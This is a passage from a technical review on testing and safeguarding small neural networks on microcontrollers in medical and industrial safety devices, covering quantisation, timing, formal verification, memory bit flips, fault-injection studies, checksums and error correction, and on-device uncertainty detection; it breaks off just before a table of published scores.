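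Mandal's results also differ by chip. At full precision, the network agreed completely with the original on both boards wherever it fitted into memory. In 8 bits, its average agreement over eight sets of motion data was 97.9% on an ESP32 and 85.7% on the Pico 2. Mandal concludes that quantisation caused all the disagreement, but quantisation alone doesn't explain why the 8-bit network did so much worse on one board. Mandal attributes the gap to the chips' arithmetic and rounding, but without a layer-by-layer comparison like Yadav's, a fault in the Pico 2's routines remains possible.

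Two larger networks in the same study almost never agreed with their originals after conversion, because the conversion had lost the range of the intermediate values. Storing those values in 16 bits raised one network's agreement on one data set from near zero to 88.1%, but the network then needed more memory and, for another data set, no longer fitted on the chip.

Makers need a separate comparison for every processor they use. In *Implementing Keyword Spotting on the MCXN947 Microcontroller with Integrated NPU* (2025), converting the network for the microcontroller's built-in neural network accelerator restructured some of the layers. *BearingNAS* (2026) describes a tool that designs bearing-fault networks for both microcontrollers and tiny processors inside the vibration sensor. A maker that moved a network from one to the other would have to repeat the comparison.

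Published losses from quantisation are mostly small for body and machine signals, but they come from benchmarks, not fielded devices. Mandal's average loss on a desktop was 0.21 points of F1, and only 0.07 for an assembly worker's gestures. Banjo and Ghoraani's 8-bit ECG network stayed within 1% of the F1 score of the graphics-processor version, but it ran on a reprogrammable chip much more powerful than a microcontroller. In *SIDE* (2026), the accuracy of a network that detects impostor sensors from their readings fell from 99.980% to 98.206%, so its error rate rose about ninetyfold, from 2 to 179 in 10,000. The 8-bit version was also slower, on a computer that was not the target microcontroller. *ArrythML* (2026) reports that quantisation made an ECG anomaly detector four times smaller and may have reduced its accuracy, but its evaluation only simulated the microcontroller.

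### Simulators, temperatures and wearers

The maker applies a known signal to the finished device so that the test includes the sensor, the converter and the clock, which a replayed file bypasses. An ECG simulator produces heartbeat signals at the tiny voltages that electrodes pick up from the skin, and a shaker table vibrates a sensor at set frequencies. For a gas detector, the maker uses test gas.

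This kind of test can expose a slow clock. Suppose a patch should take 200 readings a second but takes only 196 because its clock runs 2% slow. A four-second pause then produces 784 readings, so a rule that requires 800 does not report a pause unless it lasts at least 4.08 seconds. The patch would still pass a test that replays a recorded file, because the file contains the right number of readings.

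Clock speed changes with temperature, so the maker should repeat the test at the coldest and hottest temperatures the device will meet. The test should also cover different battery levels, because in some cheap designs the converter measures the signal against the battery voltage. When that voltage falls from 3.0 to 2.7 volts, every reading comes out 11% too high. The maker should test units from several production batches as well, because adhesives, microphones and mounts vary.

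A simulator doesn't reproduce skin, hair or sweat, so the final tests need people or working machines. Volunteers wear the device together with a trusted recorder, as in Abbott's Holter comparison, and should exercise and sleep in it. For a vibration sensor, technicians can attach a reference sensor to the same pump. Before these tests, the maker can deliberately damage recorded signals to learn which faults the tests should concentrate on. When Mandal dropped every fifth sample, the F1 score fell by only 0.13%, but it fell by 86% when the accelerometer's signal was missing.

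### Splitting data by patient, machine and site

No patient or machine may appear in both the training and the test data. Banjo and Ghoraani did not follow this rule. They trained on 80% of each patient's beats, tested on the other 20%, and reached 99.02% accuracy. They argue that this split suits a personal device that the maker calibrates to its wearer. That is reasonable for such a device, but someone would have to label some heartbeats from each new wearer. The result does not apply to a patch used without calibration. It is also weak evidence of accuracy on the same wearer a month later, because the training and test beats come from the same half-hour recordings. About 89% of the test beats were normal, so a program that always answered "normal" would have been about 89% accurate.

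Mandal trained and tested on different people in six of the eight data sets. The assembly gestures all came from one worker, so the F1 score of 94.5 on them doesn't measure how well the model recognizes another worker's gestures.

The split must also cover the sample inputs for quantisation and the 200 difficult inputs for Rane's test, which should all come from the training patients.

The maker should also hold back all data from at least one hospital or plant. Patients at one hospital have the same electrodes, nurses and labelling doctors, and pumps at one plant have the same mounting method and background vibration. A network can learn these local features, and splitting the data by patient will not reveal this. The maker should test on the held-back site once, after finalizing the model and its threshold. If it then adjusts the threshold to improve the result, that site's data has become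 training data and the maker needs another site for testing.

### Timing

A model can give the correct answer too late. If a camera that guards a press takes 165 milliseconds to react instead of 100, a hand moving at two metres a second travels another 13 centimetres before the press starts to stop.

*Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (Swami, April 2026) tested timing under load on a Jetson Orin Nano Super, a small computer whose six ordinary processor cores and graphics processor share one memory. Swami ran the same image-recognition network on the cores and on the graphics processor, with 500 everyday images and a deadline of 100 milliseconds. Other programs kept the cores busy, and the combined test also filled half the memory, held four Bluetooth connections open and wrote to disk.

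| Load | Ordinary cores, average | Ordinary cores, 99th percentile | Graphics processor, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 ms | 18.6 ms | 10.6 ms |
| Cores 25% busy | 33.4 ms | 111.4 ms | 10.6 ms |
| Cores 75% busy | 73.7 ms | 122.1 ms | 10.6 ms |
| Combined | 104.0 ms | 165.1 ms | 10.6 ms |

Every output stayed within Swami's limit for deviations, so both versions would have passed an accuracy test under every load. The late answers would also be easy to miss from the average response time. With the cores 25% busy, the average was a third of the deadline, but more than 1% of answers were late.

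The experiment is weaker as a comparison of processors because the two versions used different software and number formats, and only the graphics processor's time included preparing the image. *MultiVic* (2025), which presents a rival processor design, argues that graphics processors have unpredictable timing because programs compete for shared memory. Swami saw no such effect, even with four other programs running on the graphics processor, but tested only one board and one network. Swami works for Varian, a medical technology company owned by Siemens Healthineers, and did the study independently.

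Swami's millisecond figures do not apply to microcontrollers. A microcontroller usually runs one fixed program without a desktop-style operating system, and its timing can be very steady. The networks Yadav timed on the ESP32-S3 took 54 to 858 milliseconds to run, and half of the timings for each network lay within 15 microseconds of one another. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) tested several tiny control networks on a Nordic microcontroller. The slowest took 259 microseconds on average, about 2.5% of the time available.

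But both results describe averages or a chip running little else, and Yadav never switched on the radio. On a real device, the radio, the sensor and the memory also take up processor time. Suppose a vibration sensor has one second to process each window and needs 0.9 seconds when nothing else is running. If reconnecting the radio takes 15% of the processor's time, each window needs 0.9 / 0.85 = 1.06 seconds. The sensor falls further behind with each window, and if it can store only one spare window, it starts to lose data after 17 seconds, so a ten-second test would miss the problem.

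The maker also can't reliably estimate running time from the network's size. *Power-Performance Characterization of TinyML Systems* (2026) shows that the number of operations alone does not predict speed. One of the networks tested had 1.4 times as many multiplications as another but took 2.8 times as long. Moving the smaller network's working memory to a separate memory chip increased its running time from 54 to 90 milliseconds.

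A timing test should therefore use the final program and the worst combination of tasks, such as a reconnecting radio, a full alert queue and a log write during an arrhythmia. Engineers can program the chip to switch a pin at the start and end of each calculation, then time the pulses with an oscilloscope. *Evaluating the Energy Efficiency of NPU-Accelerated Machine Learning Inference on Embedded Microcontrollers* (2025) describes this method, including recording average and worst-case times and repeating the measurements at different temperatures and supply voltages.

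Even a long test may miss the slowest case. For critical functions, engineers can calculate an upper limit on the running time from the program code and the processor's instruction times. ACETONE, a tool from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA and its partners, turns a network into C code suited to this analysis. *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) extends the tool to processors with several cores.

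### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property for every permitted input. It works best on the code around the network. In *The Future of Safety for SaMD*, Malhotra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) explain how it can show that code never causes a numeric overflow, divides by zero or reads outside an array, and that an alarm always meets its deadline. Their examples include the driverless trains on Line 14 of the Paris Métro, where proof replaced unit testing. The paper comes from the start-up Assurea and the company Runtime Verification, which both stand to gain from wider use of these methods.

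One such proof rules out overflow when a layer sums its products. In a typical 8-bit network, a weight has a magnitude of at most 127 and an input, after subtracting the zero point, at most 255, so their product is at most 32,385 in magnitude. A 32-bit sum can hold values up to 2,147,483,647, so a layer can add 66,000 such products without overflow, whatever the sensor measures. A 16-bit sum could overflow at the second product.

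Engineers can also prove something about the network's answers. Take a tiny gas-alarm network with two inputs, a gas reading x₁ and a temperature reading x₂:

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

score = h₁ − h₂ − 50

The alarm sounds if the score is 0 or more. The maker wants to prove that it sounds whenever x₁ is between 80 and 100 and x₂ is between 20 and 40. Interval bound propagation calculates a lower and an upper bound on the value at each step. Here h₁ is between 120 and 180 and h₂ is between 40 and 80, so the score is at least 120 − 80 − 50 = −10. This bound is below 0, so it does not prove the property. It does not disprove it either, because the calculation combined the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, and no single pair of readings produces both.

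Splitting the range shows that the alarm sounds for every reading in it. The lowest possible score is 120 − 70 − 50 = 0 for x₁ from 80 to 90, and 140 − 80 − 50 = 10 for x₁ from 90 to 100. For a real network, the proof also has to account for rounding after each layer, and the number of splits can grow very quickly.

For a network with very few inputs, testing every case is simpler. Two 8-bit inputs have 65,536 combinations, which a chip can check in about a minute at one millisecond each. Four such inputs would take about 50 days. Safety Nets, which *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) analyses for aircraft collision avoidance, pair a small network with a lookup table so that together they are correct at every point on a grid of inputs. This method requires a known right answer for each point, which nobody has for every possible ten-second ECG.

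General-purpose tools are not yet dependable for this work. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of eight automatic verifiers on 912 small C programs containing neural networks or parts of them. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs, a wrong one on 3%, and none on the rest. Most wrong verdicts were false alarms, but one tool classified ten faulty programs as safe. ESBMC, which the researchers help develop, made no errors but reached a verdict on only 162 programs.

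These programs used floating-point numbers, whose rounding depends on the order of the calculations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) explains how this can make a proof about the idealised network invalid for the deployed one. Integer networks avoid this problem, but Yadav's RP2040 computed a different result from the same 8-bit file, so a proof has to describe the routines on the actual chip.

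No proof can show that the maker stated the right property or labelled the training data correctly. *When Certificates Fail* (2026) makes this point about devices that read nerve signals, where the labels only approximate what the user intended. In the gas example, the technicians may have labelled each reading with the concentration in the test cylinder when the gas at the sensor was more dilute. The network would then learn to sound the alarm at the wrong concentration, and the proof would still be valid.

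## Memory and processor faults during use

A neural network that passed every test before release can still change during use, because bits stored in memory sometimes flip from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The device usually keeps working, but with slightly different weights from those the maker tested.

### Why bits flip

One well-understood cause of memory faults at ground level is neutrons, which cosmic rays produce in the atmosphere. A neutron that strikes the silicon can release enough charge to flip a memory cell without damaging it. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) gives the flux at sea level as 13 neutrons per square centimetre per hour. *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (Ma and Bloom, 2026) estimates that, for ordinary working memory, the area in which a particle flips a given bit is about 10⁻¹⁴ square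 centimetres, within a factor of ten. Multiplying the flux by this area gives about 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ flips per bit per hour.

A network with 100,000 8-bit weights has 800,000 bits. If they are stored in working memory, one device has a bit flip about once in 1,100 years, but a maker with 100,000 devices in use should expect about 90 flips a year. The rate per device is about 10⁻⁷ flips per hour, so if every flip disabled a safety function, flips alone would use up the whole SIL 3 limit and a tenth of the SIL 2 limit. Most flips do far less harm than that, but the maker of a safety function needs evidence of how much harm they do.

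The rate of bit flips depends on where the device is. By Ma and Bloom's figures, it is about 300 times higher in an aircraft at 12 kilometres than on the ground, so a heart patch would undergo about as many flips in a ten-hour flight as in four months on the ground. Radiotherapy is a more serious case, because some treatment beams produce neutrons close to the patient's implant. *Effect of radiotherapy on cardiac implantable electronic devices* notes that studies, many of them small, found malfunctions in 0 to 20% of pacemakers and similar implants. *Impact of Radiotherapy on Malfunctions and Battery Life* lists flips in working memory as one of the mechanisms. *Influence of secondary neutrons induced by proton radiotherapy for cancer patients* describes implants that reset after radiation had overwritten protected settings, including those for arrhythmia detection. These implants run conventional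 software, but a manufacturer that added a neural network would have to protect the network's weights at least as well as those settings.

*AFarePart* (Debnath, Guha and colleagues, 2025) also lists voltage dips, electromagnetic interference and ageing as causes. A voltage dip can occur when a radio starts to transmit on a nearly empty battery, and a large motor can cause interference. Ageing matters most for flash memory, which keeps its contents without power. Flash stores each bit as trapped charge, which leaks away over the years, faster in heat and after many rewrites. None of the experiments described below measured this leakage, so they provide little evidence about how a gas detector would perform in its tenth year on a hot wall.

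How long a fault lasts depends on where it occurs. A flipped bit in an intermediate result in working memory spoils one window, and the next window overwrites it. If the program copied its weights into working memory at start-up, a flipped weight stays until the next restart, which may be years away for a gas detector. A fault in flash survives every restart, and the program copies it into working memory each time. Flash resists neutrons well, however, and *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026) relied on this to run a flash-based chip through a neutron test without reprogramming it.

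### One flipped weight

An 8-bit integer stores the number 5 as 00000101. The leftmost bit is the sign bit and counts as −128, so flipping it gives 10000101, which is −128 + 5 = −123. If the integer represents a network weight with a step size of 0.02, the flip changes the weight from 0.10 to −2.46.

Suppose a fault changes a weight from 0.10 to −2.46. If the input is 1.5, the weight's contribution to the neuron's total falls from 0.15 to −3.69, and a total of 0.90 becomes −2.94. In the many networks that replace negative totals with zero, the neuron then outputs zero, as it does when the pattern it responds to, such as a steep rise in the ECG, is absent.

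A flip in the lowest bit turns 5 into 4. The weight changes from 0.10 to 0.08 and the total from 0.90 to 0.87, which will rarely change the network's answer.

In both cases the rest of the calculation runs normally. Because −123 is a valid weight, the arithmetic raises no error, and the last step still produces scores that add up to one. The damaged network might give nearly every window a score of 0.97 for "normal rhythm", which is also what a clinic would see from a healthy patient.

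Each neuron also adds a fixed number, called a bias, which 8-bit networks usually store in 32 bits. *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2024) simulated bit flips in 8-bit networks that label the parts of an image. Flips in the weights mattered only in the first layer, and flips in the biases did far more damage. Any protection for the weights should therefore cover the biases too.

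### What fault-injection experiments found

Engineers study these faults by causing them deliberately, which is called fault injection. In *SPINE*, Guimarães, Kersz and colleagues (2026) did this on a real microcontroller board with an Arm Cortex-M3 processor. They used three networks that sort satellite images into six kinds of land cover, each with 840 to 3,744 weights stored in 8 or 4 bits. A debugger flipped a random bit in one layer, and the board then classified every test image. If all the answers matched those of the undamaged network, the debugger left the flip in place and added another. When an answer changed, the tool recorded the flips, then restored the weights and started again if it needed more errors from that layer, aiming for 100 wrong answers per layer.

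The first layers were the most sensitive to bit flips, while some later layers could take many flips before any answer changed. Among the 4-bit versions, networks that packed two weights into each byte failed sooner than those that gave each weight its own byte, because a packed byte has no spare bits in which a flip is harmless. Most silent errors came from flips in low-order bits. Flips in the sign bit of an 8-bit weight mostly crashed the program.

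Ma and Bloom found the opposite about the sign bit. They simulated flips in six 8-bit networks that predict a number, such as the remaining life of an aircraft engine. Flips in the sign bit caused 55.5% of the added error, flips in the next bit 31.6%, and flips in the other six bits together 12.8%. Part of the disagreement comes from what each team measured. Guimarães and colleagues counted changed answers while the program kept running. Ma and Bloom measured how far the predictions moved, in a simulation with no device program to crash. Guimarães and colleagues do not explain their crashes, which may be specific to their code, because a weight is ordinary data and a wrong value would not normally stop a program. A maker should inject flips into its own program before assuming that the worst ones will cause a visible crash.

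Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026) compared number formats for storing weights in *The Weight of a Bit*. They exposed a real memory chip without error correction to a strong electromagnetic pulse, read back the damaged weights and ran the networks on a graphics processor. The four image networks were far larger than any that run on a microcontroller. A pulse changed 6 to 7.5% of the bits in the affected memory, whatever the format. Networks in 32-bit floating point did no better than guessing afterwards, because a flip in the exponent can enormously increase a weight or turn it into "not a number". Bit flips cannot move an 8-bit weight outside the range from −128 to 127.

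Breier and colleagues conclude that 8-bit weights offer the best compromise, but the advantage depends heavily on the network and on where the damage occurs. Their 8-bit VGG-11 network kept 68.1% accuracy, almost the same as before, when the damage was in the middle, but fell to 0.15% when it was in the first layers. The middle of VGG-11 is a single layer of about 100 million weights, with a redundancy that no microcontroller network has. The smallest network, ResNet-18, fell from 68.8% to between 0.07% and 6.4% with 8-bit weights. The floating-point networks did worse, but their failures are easier to detect, since a program can check for "not a number" in one instruction. Someone with physical access to a device could also cause such faults deliberately.

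Pruning, which removes the least important weights to save memory, probably makes networks more fragile. *Fault Tolerance in Quantized and Pruned Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) found in simulation that bit flips changed a network's answers more easily the more heavily it was pruned. The simulations of image-labelling networks gave the same result. The usual explanation is that flips in the removed weights would have done no harm. However, *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection* (2025) points out that a smaller network also has fewer bits to hit. If pruning removes 90% of the stored weights, a device suffers a tenth as many flips, so the pruned network is worse overall only if each flip is more than ten times as likely to do harm.

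*Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (Dangarikar and Merkel, 2026) found no clear effect of pruning on fault tolerance. The study simulated a small network that recognizes handwritten digits and set 40% of the weights left after pruning to zero. Accuracy averaged 70% for the unpruned network, 94% after 40% pruning and 72% after 80% pruning. The unpruned network's accuracy had a standard deviation of 31 points over five runs, so these differences mean little. Setting a weight to zero is also a milder fault than a bit flip that turns 0.10 into −2.46. For both reasons, the study is weak evidence against the other simulations, which flipped bits.

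The processor can fail as well. Porsia, Perlo and colleagues (2025), in *On the resilience of INT8 Quantized Neural Networks on Low-Power RISC-V Devices*, simulated 1,174 faults in the circuit that multiplies integers in a low-power processor, each holding one wire at 0 or 1. On a set of everyday images, average accuracy fell by 72.7 percentage points, from about 92% to 19%. Most faults either did little harm or reduced the network to guessing. The simulation applied the faults only to the network's multiplications. On a real chip, other code may use the same circuit, so some of these faults would probably crash the device, which is easier to detect than wrong outputs.

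Tests in particle beams are closer to real use, but mostly involve larger chips. In *Evaluation of Xilinx Deep Learning Processing Unit under Neutron Irradiation* (2022), a small share of the bit flips changed a classification. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (2026) reports wrong outputs that the researchers could not trace because they had kept no checksums of the memory. A manufacturer investigating a complaint has the same problem if its devices do not record failed checks.

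### Defences and what they miss

The costs below are for a network with 100 kilobytes of weights that classifies ten-second ECG windows.

| Defence | Extra memory | Extra time | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checksum over stored weights | 4 bytes | One pass through the weights per check | Flips in intermediate results, processor faults |
| Error-correcting memory | 12.5% | Almost none | Large bursts of flips, processor faults |
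| Limits on layer outputs | Two numbers per layer | One or two comparisons per value | Wrong values within the limits |
| Repeated inference | A few bytes | Doubles the computing | Flipped weights, permanent processor faults |
| Watchdog timer | None | Almost none | Wrong answers from a program that keeps running |
| Stored test input | About 4,000 bytes per window | One inference per test | Flips that do not affect that input, sensor faults |

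A manufacturer can count a check towards diagnostic coverage only for the faults the check detects. The manufacturer can inject bit flips into the finished program to measure what share of them the check detects.

A checksum is a short number that the maker calculates from the weights at release. The device regularly recalculates it and compares the result with the original. A plain sum is a poor checksum because two sign flips in opposite directions cancel out. A 32-bit cyclic redundancy check, a standard checksum, detects every single-bit flip and every burst of up to 32 neighbouring bits. At ten processor cycles per byte, a 100-megahertz chip checks the whole network in 10 milliseconds. If the check runs once an hour, the device may classify up to 360 windows with a damaged weight before it detects the fault.

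The checksum cannot repair corrupted weights, so the device needs a second copy of them, which takes another 100 kilobytes. The checksum also cannot confirm that the original weights were correct. If the factory loads the wrong file together with that file's checksum, every check passes.

Breier and colleagues describe a lower-overhead method, RADAR, which stores two bits for each group of weights. On ResNet-18 it detected 96.1% of attacks, using 5.6 kilobytes of memory and about 1% more computing. *SANAI* (2026) stores the check in the lowest bits of the weights, so it needs no extra memory, but it needs a custom circuit. Its main version detects any single flip. The alternative version misses every flip in the sign bit, because these flips change a weight by exactly 128 and leave that check's result unchanged.

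Error-correcting memory typically adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, which lets the hardware correct one flipped bit in each group and detect two. The maker has to choose a chip with this feature at the start, because a software update cannot add it. In Ma and Bloom's simulation, a third of the particle strikes flipped several neighbouring bits. Error correction let the networks withstand a median of 1.62 times as many flips before their error rose by 5%, but only 1.07 times as many before it rose by 50%. The networks typically reached those error levels only after between one bit in 1,000 and one in ten had flipped. A device on the ground will almost never collect that many flips, so these limited gains matter less there, and error correction is probably the best of these defences against isolated flips.

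Error correction protects only the memory. In the 2022 neutron test, it protected the software well but left the logic that ran the network exposed. Storing three copies of each weight and using the majority value also works, but takes three times the memory. *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI* (2025) reduces the extra memory by copying only the most critical weights.

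Limits on layer outputs suit floating-point networks, where a bit flip can produce an enormous number. They hardly help 8-bit networks, whose values are already limited. In Ma and Bloom's tests, limits removed only 1 to 2% of the added error. In the example of the flipped weight, the neuron's output was zero, which no limit would reject.

In repeated inference, the device classifies each window twice and compares the results. This catches a temporary fault in an intermediate result or in the processor. It misses a flipped bit in a stored weight or a stuck wire in the multiplier, because both runs produce the same wrong result. The method uses twice the energy, and a vibration sensor that needs 0.9 seconds to process each one-second window has no time for a second run.

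A watchdog timer is a hardware counter that restarts the chip unless the program resets it at regular intervals. It catches hangs and many crashes, and the restart also reloads from flash any weights held in working memory. It does not detect wrong answers, because the program can still reset the timer on time when the network answers "normal" to every input.

For a stored-input test, the maker saves a recorded window with its correct output, and the device classifies the window at intervals. This is the only check in the table that would catch most of the serious multiplier faults that Porsia and colleagues simulated. It is much less likely to catch a single bit flip, since in experiments by Guimarães and colleagues, flips could accumulate without changing the answer to any test image. If a flip changes the answer on 1% of inputs, one stored window has a 1% chance of revealing it. Twenty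 windows raise the chance to 18% and need 80 kilobytes. Comparing a checksum of every layer's output, as Yadav did on the RP2040, detects more flips, because a flip often alters intermediate values without changing the final answer.

A device can pass this test with a dead sensor because the stored window bypasses the sensor, the wiring and the converter. A gas detector whose bead is coated with silicone will recognise the stored leak every hour but read zero during a real one, so it still needs proof tests with gas.

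## Checking each reading on the device and falling back safely

A device can pass every memory check and still feed its network a useless reading. For example, an electrode comes loose, a technician mounts a vibration sensor badly, or a patient has a heart condition that was missing from the training data. The network still returns an answer. Software around the network can check each reading before and after the network processes it, and switch to a safer response if a check fails. The checks that need the least computation should run first, so that the device uses little energy on readings it will reject.

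### Physical plausibility

The first check is whether the reading is physically possible. A 10-bit converter like the one in the Zio AT produces values from 0 to 1,023, and a run of readings at either end means the signal has left the converter's range. Readings that never change also suggest a fault, because a working sensor always produces a little noise. If noise changes the last digit half of the time, then at 200 readings a second, 30 identical readings in a row would occur by chance about once in two months, so a device can safely treat such a run as a fault.

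Other limits on a reading come from the equipment being measured. The metal of a bearing cannot heat up by 40 degrees in a second, so a jump of that size suggests a wiring fault. The device can also compare two sensors. If the motor current shows that a pump is running but the vibration sensor measures almost nothing, the vibration sensor has probably come off.

These checks need only a few comparisons and a few bytes of memory, but they cannot detect a wrong reading that looks normal, such as the zero from a silicone-coated gas detector. Only test gas or a second detector that works differently, such as an infrared one, would expose that fault.

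### Signal quality

A signal can stay within every physical limit and still be useless. *From Biosignals to Bedside* (Oloko-Oba, Esenogho and Aruleba, 2026) describes how movement changes the area, pressure and moisture of the contact between electrode and skin, which weakens an ECG and adds stray voltages. A signal-quality check sorts windows of the signal into usable and unusable. It might measure how far the baseline wanders, or check whether two different beat detectors find the same beats.

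The check can also reject the events the device is supposed to find. If it rejects windows with irregular beats, for example, it discards atrial fibrillation as noise. Oloko-Oba and colleagues warn that simple detectors make this mistake. If the check rejects 3% of true episodes and the network detects 99.5% of the rest, the device detects 96.5% of all episodes. The maker has to test the check on real arrhythmias as well as on noise.

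Ibrahim, Meijer and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Remote ECG Monitoring under Energy Constraints*, tested such checks on real noise. They used 18 long ECG recordings from people going about their day, in which some stretches were labelled too noisy to analyse. They trained five kinds of detector only on usable signal and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a random bad window gets a higher alarm score than a random good one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

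All five detectors scored about 0.97 or more. One of the best, at 0.990, was a small autoencoder, a network that compresses a window and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs noise poorly, so a large error marks a bad window. For each ten-second window, the autoencoder needed 10.8 kilobytes of working memory, about 10 milliseconds and less than 0.1 millijoules. That is at most 10 microwatts, or about an eighth of what a 3-volt coin cell can supply for a year. The result is encouraging, but 18 recordings is a small sample, and the researchers measured energy, time and memory on the chip but accuracy only on a PC.

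### Distance from the training data

A clean signal may still be unlike anything in the training data. Deep SVDD can detect this with a small network trained to map every training window to a point near a fixed centre. The alarm score is the squared distance from that centre. If the centre is (1, 2), a familiar window might land at (1.1, 1.8), with a score of 0.05, and an unfamiliar one at (2.5, 0), with a score of 6.25. The device rejects windows whose score exceeds a threshold.

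Ibrahim and colleagues tested this on 12-lead ECGs from a database of almost 19,000 patients. They left one group of heart conditions out of the training data and checked whether the detector gave those ECGs higher scores than familiar ones. Deep SVDD's best AUROC was 0.78 for thickened heart muscle, 0.77 for conduction disturbances, 0.67 for heart attacks and 0.66 for changes in the part of the ECG that follows each beat. An AUROC of 0.67 means that a randomly chosen heart-attack ECG would score higher than a randomly chosen familiar one about two times in three, compared with one in two for guessing. Detection would probably be worse on a single-channel patch, which records less information than a 12-lead ECG.

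In a second test, the researchers added electrode noise to about a sixth of the recordings and ran Deep SVDD as a filter before a classifier. They counted a decision as correct if the filter rejected an unsuitable recording or the classifier labelled a suitable one correctly. With the filter, the share of correct decisions rose by 15 to 19 percentage points, to between 62% and 65%. The filter rejected 22 to 35% of all recordings. These results are optimistic because the researchers chose the rejection threshold using the test recordings.

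The energy per window is

E = E_f + (1 − r) × E_c

where E_f is the energy of the filter, E_c that of the classifier and r the share of windows the filter rejects. With the smaller of two classifiers, the total was 1.9 to 7.0 millijoules, against about 1.75 for the classifier alone. The filter saves some classifier runs, but in this case it cost more than it saved. A common alternative runs the classifier many times with random parts switched off and measures how much the answers differ. With 30 runs this took 52.5 millijoules. A 220 milliamp-hour coin cell that has to last a 14-day wear period supplies about 20 millijoules per window for the whole device, so the filter is affordable and the 30 runs are not. Two of the four researchers work for NXP, which makes the chip they measured.

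Some industrial results look better. In *Adaptive Unknown Fault Detection and Few-Shot Continual Learning for Condition Monitoring* (2026), a monitor for ultrasonic metal welding flagged every sample from a damaged tool it had not been trained on, and classified 94% of the known conditions correctly. *Evaluating deep learning models for fault diagnosis of a rotating machinery* (2024) compares four methods in six scenarios. The best flagged 97.5% of unfamiliar examples on average, but also 10.3% of familiar ones. At that rate, a pump sensor that analyses one window an hour would wrongly flag two or three familiar windows a day. The two weakest methods flagged only about 70% of unfamiliar examples, and 41% in the worst scenario.

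### Why confidence stays high on bad input

The last check uses the network's own output. The obvious choice is the highest score, but this can stay high when the input is bad. The final step of a typical classifier turns raw scores z₁ and z₂ into numbers that add up to one:

p₁ = e^z₁ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂)

Raw scores of 2 and 0 give p₁ = 0.88. In many networks the raw scores grow roughly in proportion to the strength of the input. If interference makes the same pattern three times as strong, the raw scores become about 6 and 0, and p₁ rises to 0.998. The confidence has increased even though the input is now further from anything in the training data. The network also has no output for "none of these", so an ECG classifier divides its whole score among the rhythms it was trained on, even when the electrode isn't touching the patient.

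*QUTE* (Ghanathe and Wilton, 2024) measured the effect in image networks of four sizes. The largest was right on 89% of clean pictures and 25% of pictures spoiled by distortions such as fog and blur. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 6 percentage points on clean pictures and 43 on spoiled ones. The smallest network was much less accurate on clean pictures, but its gap on spoiled ones was only 28 points.

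In another test, a small network trained on handwritten digits also received pictures of clothing. Using its confidence to tell the two apart gave an AUROC of 0.07, so in 93% of pairs it gave the clothing higher confidence than a correctly classified digit. The same check scored 0.90 on unfamiliar spoken words and 0.88 on unfamiliar photographs, so raw confidence sometimes works well, but the maker has to test it for each network.

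### Three methods built for microcontrollers

An ensemble is a group of separately trained networks whose answers the device averages. The networks mostly agree on familiar input but often disagree on unfamiliar input, which lowers the average confidence. But five networks take up to five times the storage and computing, which few microcontrollers can spare. The three methods below get a similar signal from a single run of one network.

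**QUTE** adds several small output blocks to the end of the network. During training, the developers also attach temporary outputs, called early exits, to the middle layers. Before each batch of training examples, the software copies the weights of each early exit into one of the final blocks, so each block learns from a different depth of the network and the blocks react differently to bad input. After training, the developers delete the early exits and the original output. On the device, the network runs once and the software averages the blocks' answers. When the average confidence over recent readings falls below a threshold, the device reports a probable loss of accuracy.

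For one image network, QUTE's blocks added about 8,200 weights, which take 8 kilobytes at 8 bits each. An older method that keeps its early exits on the device added 397,000 weights. QUTE fitted on a chip with 256 kilobytes of storage and 64 kilobytes of working memory. The older method exceeded the available memory by 270 kilobytes, and an ordinary ensemble exceeded it by 1.9 kilobytes. On a larger chip, QUTE was 31% faster than the older method and 47% faster than the ensemble.

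**TCUQ** compares each reading with the ones just before it. As Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2025), in *TCUQ*, describe it, the device keeps the last 16 or 20 results in a small buffer and calculates four signals:

- how much the scores differ from those one, two and four steps earlier
- how much the network's internal features have changed
- how often the predicted label has changed
- how low the current confidence is

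If the label is "atrial fibrillation" now and was the same two steps ago, but was "normal" one and four steps ago, two of the three comparisons disagree, so the third signal is 2/3. A formula combines the signals into one risk score, using fixed weights that the developers fit once on labelled examples. The device withholds its answer when this score is among the highest 10% so far, but in the standard settings it does so for at most 15% of all readings. For an ECG network with four classes and 32 feature values, a 16-step buffer needs 16 × (32 + 4) = 576 bytes.

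This design is risky in a safety device. If an electrode stays loose for days, the threshold adjusts to the bad scores and the device goes back to accepting most readings. The 15% limit has the same effect. An arrhythmia or a gas leak is also a sudden change, so the method may withhold the first reading of a real event.

**SNAP-UQ** looks for unusual behaviour inside the network. In Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2025), in *SNAP-UQ*, small add-ons at two layers predict what the next layer will produce, and how much this normally varies. For each value, the device calculates

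((a − μ) / σ)²

where a is the actual value, μ the prediction and σ the normal variation. With μ = 2.0 and σ = 0.5, an actual value of 2.3 gives 0.36 and a value of 4.0 gives 16. The device averages these numbers and converts the result into an uncertainty score. It needs no buffer. An add-on that predicts 128 values from a 32-number summary has about 8,400 weights, and the researchers put the total cost at a few tens of kilobytes of storage and under 2% more computing.

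The table gives the published scores. An accuracy drop means accuracy over 100 consecutive predictions fell more than three standard deviations below normal. The drop-detection score is 1 if the method flags every drop without a false alarm. The last column is the AUROC for telling right predictions from wrong ones.

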